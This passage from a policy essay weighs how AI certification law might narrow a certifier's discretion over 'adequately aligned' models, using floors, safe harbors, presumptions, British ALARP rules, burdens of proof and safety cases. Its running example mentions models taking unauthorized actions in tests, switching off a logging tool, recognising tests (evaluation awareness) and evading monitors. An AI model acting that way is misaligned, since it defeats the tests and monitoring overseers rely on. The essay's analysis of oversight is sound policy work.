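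If a certifier kept demanding more tests, a developer could also ask a court to order it to decide. Federal law lets judges compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". That standard is also vague, and courts are usually patient with agencies doing difficult technical work. The certifier could cite its latest request as proof that it was still working.

Even when a developer wins in court, the court usually sends the decision back to the agency instead of granting a license. The Supreme Court decided *State Farm* about 20 months after the agency dropped its rule. A developer releasing a new model every seven weeks would have released about a dozen others in that time. A court can grant a temporary injunction within days, but the developer must first show that it will probably win, and few judges would put a possibly dangerous model back online because of an argument about what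 "adequate" means.

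## Ways to narrow the certifier's discretion

A court can correct a certifier only after the certifier has decided, which is often too late to matter. A legislature can act earlier by answering some of the seven questions that "adequately" leaves open and letting the certifier answer the rest. This approach falls between wording A, which allowed at most 1 unauthorized action in 1,000 prescribed scenarios, and wording B, which required only that a model be adequately aligned.

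### Floors, safe harbors and presumptions

The simplest mixed design combines a numerical limit with an open standard. Suppose the certifier may not approve a model with more than five unauthorized actions in the 1,000 scenarios, and a model within that limit must also be adequately aligned. The developer's model had three incidents, so it is within the limit, but the certifier still has to decide whether it is adequately aligned, because the legislature has settled only how much risk is too much on this one test.

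A loose floor only needs to catch plainly bad models, so chance causes fewer mistakes than under wording A. A model with a true rate of 10 in 1,000 would clear a floor of five about one time in 15. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail it less than once in 1,000 attempts, compared with about one time in four under wording A. But a floor doesn't stop a certifier from refusing approval arbitrarily, and a certifier under pressure to approve may treat the minimum as the whole test.

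A safe harbor limits the certifier's power to reject models. The certifier must approve any model with at most one incident, and may approve others that it finds adequately aligned. This protects a good model from a hostile certifier. However, the certifier would have to approve a qualifying model even if it discovered that the model had recognized every scenario as a test.

The table shows what each design does with a given number of incidents.

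| Design | 0 or 1 | 2 to 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Floor of 5 | Certifier decides | Certifier decides | Refuse |
| Safe harbor of 1 | Approve | Certifier decides | Certifier decides |
| Floor and safe harbor | Approve | Certifier decides | Refuse |
| Wording B | Certifier decides | Certifier decides | Certifier decides |

A presumption, which American nuclear law and Colorado's first AI act both used, is a weaker form of safe harbor. The certifier has to treat a model with at most one incident as adequately aligned unless somebody produces good enough evidence that it isn't, which could include evidence of evaluation awareness. Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, considered a safe harbor for low radiation doses but chose a presumption, under which regulators would accept very low risks unless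 they had "strong and compelling reasons" not to. Someone still has to judge which reasons are strong and compelling, but that is a narrower question than whether a risk is acceptable.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that a regulator set minimum standards for the safety framework that each large developer publishes. The framework would have to cover misalignment and loss of control. Private verifiers might eventually check whether a developer follows its framework, but only the government could judge whether the framework is good enough. A developer that passed would get no immunity from lawsuits and no presumption in its favor, so a jury could still find that it had been careless.

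ARI also wants a rule that the public's safety margin can never shrink, even if better techniques justify looser technical requirements. Developers could then no longer weaken their commitments at will, as ARI says each of the three leading developers has done in the past two years. But a mistaken requirement would be hard to remove, because the regulator would have to show that the change preserved the safety margin, and there is no agreed way to measure that margin for alignment.

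### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law has combined numerical limits with judgment for decades. Employers must reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually express as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). "Reasonably practicable" got its accepted meaning in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A section of underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards, and his widow sued. The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been too expensive, according to the Barbados Labour Department's training document *Reasonably Practicable*.

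Lord Justice Asquith said a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of a precaution. To skip the precaution, the owner must show "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. The Board had not shown this, so the widow won.

If a precaution costs *B* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* by Δ*P*, the employer must take it unless

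*B* > *k* × Δ*P* × *L*

where *k* is larger than 1. The Hand formula is the same with *k* set to 1, except that the injured person usually has to prove negligence. ALARP therefore favors safety twice, through the multiplier and through the burden of proof.

No court has said how large *k* should be, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has no formula for it. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis does describe rules of thumb from the nuclear industry. Under these, costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high risks to the public.

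HSE also sorts risks into three bands, which it set out for all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001):

- A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable. The employer has to reduce it almost regardless of cost, or stop.
- A risk between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 is tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable.
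- A risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable, and inspectors don't usually press for more.

In the middle band, an employer has to answer "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The wording is from HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn manual on major industrial hazards.

Suppose ten people work beside a chemical plant's reactor, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of dying in an explosion. That puts them in the middle band, near the top. A blast wall would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000, cost £500,000 and last 25 years. It would save

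(4 / 10,000) × 10 × 25 = 0.1 lives

on average. At £2 million per life, somewhat above the £1.65 million that HSE used in 2008, the benefit is £200,000. The wall costs 2.5 times as much as it saves, so an employer could skip it under the Hand formula but not under ALARP with a factor of 3. If the workers' risk were 1 in 500, the employer would have to reduce it before anyone did this sum.

The bands settle two questions that "adequately aligned" leaves open, by setting an upper limit on risk and a level at which the regulator stops asking for more. *Edwards* settles a third, the burden of proof. Applying the middle band still takes a lot of judgment. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy cases, spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees and spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150, but says that many real decisions are less obvious and that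 there is "no simple formula".

### The same test for a frontier model

Suppose a frontier model might help someone start an epidemic that kills 8 million people, or one in 1,000 people alive. The developer could halve the chance of this by adding a second, independent monitoring system for $50 million a year.

The certifier first has to find which risk band applies. If the epidemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, any one person's risk of dying in it is 1 in 1,000,000 a year, on the edge of "broadly acceptable". HSE's limit for the public would even permit a 10% yearly chance, or an expected 800,000 deaths a year. The bands give this absurd result because HSE designed them for people who live or work near a particular hazard, whereas a global disaster spreads its risk thinly over everyone.

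HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It treats the risk of a single accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year, so the same 1 in 1,000 chance is five times too high. Legislators who borrowed the British figures for an AI statute would have to specify which criterion applied, and the one for large accidents is the better fit.

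The certifier then has to compare the monitor's cost with its benefit. If each life is valued at $10 million, the epidemic would do $80 trillion of damage.

| Yearly chance of the epidemic | Yearly damage the monitor prevents | Cost ÷ benefit | Required if *k* is 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $40 billion | 0.001 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $40 million | 1.25 | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | $4 million | 12.5 | No |

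Like the Hand formula, this calculation can't settle the matter, because nobody knows the probability of the disaster and therefore which row is right. Nobody knows whether the monitor would halve that probability either, since a model or attacker that could evade the first monitor might also evade the second. HSE recommends varying uncertain assumptions to see whether the answer changes, and here it does.

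Under *Edwards*, a developer without the numbers loses because it can't show that a precaution is grossly disproportionate to the risk. That result is sensible for one monitor, but the developer would also lose on a hundred further precautions, including delaying the model for a year. Somebody has to decide when the developer has done enough, and they can't use the test to do so without probabilities.

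For most industries, HSE avoids this problem by relying on good practice, which means measures it has recognized as satisfying the law after discussion with employers, unions and others. Few employers ever have to compare a risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. But HSE says that where a new technology has no relevant good practice, inspectors must go back to that comparison, which requires the missing probabilities. It also says that a strict measure does not become good practice just because a few companies have adopted it. An AI certifier that relied on good practice would have a lot of power to decide which practices among the five or so frontier developers became compulsory for the others.

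### Goals that turn into limits

A legislature could instead leave wording B in force and publish 1 incident in 1,000 scenarios as a non-binding goal. A certifier could still approve the model with three incidents, but would have to explain the gap. American nuclear regulators have used their safety goals in roughly this way. The usual worry is that officials will ignore a number they don't have to follow, but in Britain the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found that optional targets were being treated as mandatory.

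British nuclear inspectors have a set of numerical objectives that tell them when further scrutiny would waste their time. One applies to people who live near a plant. The regulator took the 1 in 1,000,000 figure and divided it by the estimated risk of fatal cancer from radiation, which is 5% per sievert:

(1 / 1,000,000) ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts of radiation a year, mostly from natural and medical sources, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. The regulator's guidance describes its dose objectives as reflecting modern standards, so companies and inspectors came to treat them as targets. In 2006 the regulator lowered some of the objectives because typical doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had hardly changed. Plants that did better than required therefore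 led to stricter objectives for later plants.

Some inspectors similarly came to treat good practice as a fixed requirement. When Hitachi-GE sought approval for a reactor design already used abroad, some inspectors objected to how high it lifted spent fuel, citing a 30-centimeter limit from Sizewell B, a British plant with a different layout. One suggested remedy was a ramp that needed a structure 230 meters long. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense.

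The taskforce was probably more alert to excessive caution than to excessive risk, because the government had asked it for ways to speed up nuclear projects. HSE calls it a fallacy that ALARP means constantly raising standards. But that supports the taskforce's point, since the pressure came from how people used the guidance, as Schauer's account of convergence would predict. An AI developer that wanted quick approval would have the same reason to treat a goal as a limit.

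The taskforce also wanted to drop the word "gross" and ask only whether a precaution is proportionate. In the UK Supreme Court case *Quantum v Baker*, Lord Mance had already called the word "an unjustified gloss" on the statute (paragraph 84, according to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*). Lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding. So more than 60 years after *Edwards*, British judges had still not settled how much extra weight to give safety.

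The UK government has promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to have an expert panel report on the risk framework by June 2026, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that clarifications of key risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

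### Stating the burden and the confidence level

A statute can specify who must prove what, and with how much confidence, even if it leaves much else open. Suppose the developer must show with 95% confidence that its model takes unauthorized actions in fewer than 1 in 100 prescribed scenarios. If it records three incidents in 1,000 scenarios, it can show that the rate is below about 1 in 130, so it passes. If the statute required 99% confidence, the same results would narrowly fail. The certifier has no discretion in either case, and the developer can calculate beforehand how many more scenarios it would need to run.

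A statute that required "95% confidence that the model is aligned" would look precise but leave the certifier free to choose the confidence figure it reports. A 95% confidence level calculated from test results accounts only for sampling error. It doesn't account for evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently, and no standard calculation turns that doubt into a percentage.

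The burden of proof is easier to state, and it doesn't depend on calculation. ARI would put it on the developer in ordinary cases. If the developer and the government disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to halt further development or deployment until they resolved the dispute. In an emergency, the burden would move to the government. Senior officials could stop a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

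The emergency procedure limits an official's misuse of a vague test to three days, compared with the 45 days a provisional order could last under the July FRONTIER bill. This limit is useful when nobody can agree on how to define the test. The ordinary procedure is riskier. If a dispute alone is enough to stop development, an examiner with a grudge could keep it stopped by continuing to object, so the developer would need a deadline or a judge there too.

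### Reasons that bind the next decision

Even a statute that sets no number could require a certifier to publish its reasons and follow them in later decisions. Suppose the certifier approves the model with three incidents because none of them did damage and the previous model had nine. The next developer's model also has three harmless incidents, but its previous model had only two. The certifier now has to say whether the improvement or the lack of damage was decisive, and either answer limits what it can approve the year after. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* makes some use of this idea by suggesting that inspectors look at comparable cases, though it doesn't define "gross".

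Requiring the certifier to follow its earlier decisions is the best protection against its treating like cases differently. However, this settles none of the seven questions before the first decision, and a lenient first decision could bind the certifier to leniency in later cases.

A certifier that makes only about ten decisions a year could make them more useful by stating separately how it answered each question. Later developers could rely on a statement such as "We compare a model with the developer's previous one" even if their models and incidents were completely different. The statement also reveals no trade secrets, so the certifier could publish it while keeping the test logs confidential. Outsiders could then check whether the certifier had changed the comparison from one company to the next, though not whether it had read the logs correctly.

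Having two examiners assess the same model would also reveal discretion. In the second phase of ARI's plan, the government and a private verifier would both examine each developer, and a large difference between their findings would trigger a review. If two competent examiners often disagreed about the same evidence under the same standard, the regulator would learn roughly where the standard was too vague. Frequent agreement would be weaker evidence that the standard was clear, because both examiners might be copying the developer's view.

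### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author starts with the conclusion and breaks it into claims that somebody can examine separately. For the developer in the example, these might be:

1. In tests, the model rarely takes unauthorized actions.
2. The tests resemble the work that users will give it.
3. The model behaves about the same whether or not it suspects a test.
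4. When it does misbehave, the monitoring system catches it before it does serious damage.

The certifier still applies wording B, but now has to accept or reject each claim. The incident with the logging tool counts only slightly against the first claim, because it happened once in 1,000 scenarios, but it counts heavily against the fourth. The lenient certifier and the strict one could find that they disagree only about whether monitoring would still work if a model switched off logging, which the developer could then test with an experiment.

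The breakdown can also show that a conclusion is weaker than it seems. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the four claims, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is

0.95^4 ≈ 81%

In the earlier example, approval made sense only above about 95% confidence. To reach that level, the reviewer would need to be nearly 99% sure of every claim. A reviewer who only checked that each step seemed reasonable might never notice that their confidence was too low.

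Requiring a convincing argument instead of adequate alignment doesn't reduce the certifier's total discretion, because "convincing" is as vague as "adequate". A certifier determined to approve the model can find all four claims convincing, and one determined to refuse can always doubt the third. But either one has to put a specific judgment on record, which other experts can challenge and later evidence can contradict. If the certifier accepted the third claim and researchers showed a month later that the model behaved much worse when it didn't suspect a test, it would be clear which judgment had been wrong.

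A more serious problem is that people write safety cases to get them accepted. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. Frontier developers will usually want to release a model by the time they write its safety case, so they could make the same mistake.

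The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce describes a related problem in Britain, where nuclear companies often add safeguards they consider pointless, or do more work on the safety case, because this is easier than defending their own argument. In its words, a regulator can be happy to say "not good enough" without saying what would be. The taskforce wants shorter safety cases that companies use to run their plants, rather than "a paper exercise for regulatory approval", as Nuclear Engineering International quotes it. The regulator is also revising the principles its inspectors use to judge safety cases. The final version is expected in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

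Safety cases work best when the certifier must also publish its reasons. If only the developer has to explain itself, the certifier can keep sending the safety case back. Requiring the certifier to name the claim it rejects and say what evidence would change its mind makes it much harder to refuse arbitrarily by endlessly demanding more evidence.

### Getting more specific as knowledge grows

A legislature could also start with wording B and move toward wording A. For frontier AI, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) recommends that governments start mostly with broad principles, have regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently build their own expertise. Under this approach, the requirements should probably become more like rules over time, and some could be rules from the beginning.

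Their recommendation depends on seven assumptions:

- Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at assessing what a company does than at writing detailed rules.
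- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

If some of these are false, Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better. Most of them still look right at the end of 2026. The sixth is the least secure, because a regulator that lacks expertise will also struggle to assess a developer's practices, and vague wording does the most harm when assessors are under pressure. The second step, close oversight, is therefore essential to the plan.

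Illinois has joined California and New York in relying on developers' own safety frameworks, and CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), defends this approach as a way to learn. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies check their claims, and legislators use what they learn to write later laws. The report treats SB 53 as a first step and says California still has to work out how detailed the frameworks should be and strengthen its system for evaluating models.

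In the example, California's approach would produce the test logs and the developer's explanation of them, but nobody would have to decide whether three incidents were too many. ARI complained in July that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately, which was a fair description of American law. The two positions are more compatible than they appear, because a regulator setting ARI's minimum standards would need the kind of evidence that California's SB 53 generates.

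ARI's blueprint also gives a good example of making a standard more specific. The SAFE AI draft leaves "meaningful" human oversight open, but the blueprint breaks it into several conditions. One is that the volume and speed of the AI's output still let a supervisor properly assess each action. The engineer who approved 10,000 code changes in an eight-hour day would clearly fail this condition, but an official would still have to judge whether an engineer who approved 200 met it.

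The plan fails if nobody takes the next step. That could happen because officials may like their discretion, developers may like the lack of limits, and legislators have other things to do. To prevent this, ARI proposes updating the standards on a fixed cycle and ending the whole scheme after nine years unless Congress renews it. Even with yearly updates, a developer could release about seven models between versions of the standards.

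Congress could settle some of the questions without waiting for better science. More research will help show how low a failure rate developers can achieve and how to measure it, but it won't determine which harms matter, whether a model's benefits can excuse them, or who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive. Congress could decide now that switching off a logging tool counts against a model, that finding security flaws in Firefox doesn't make up for it, and that the developer bears the burden of proof.
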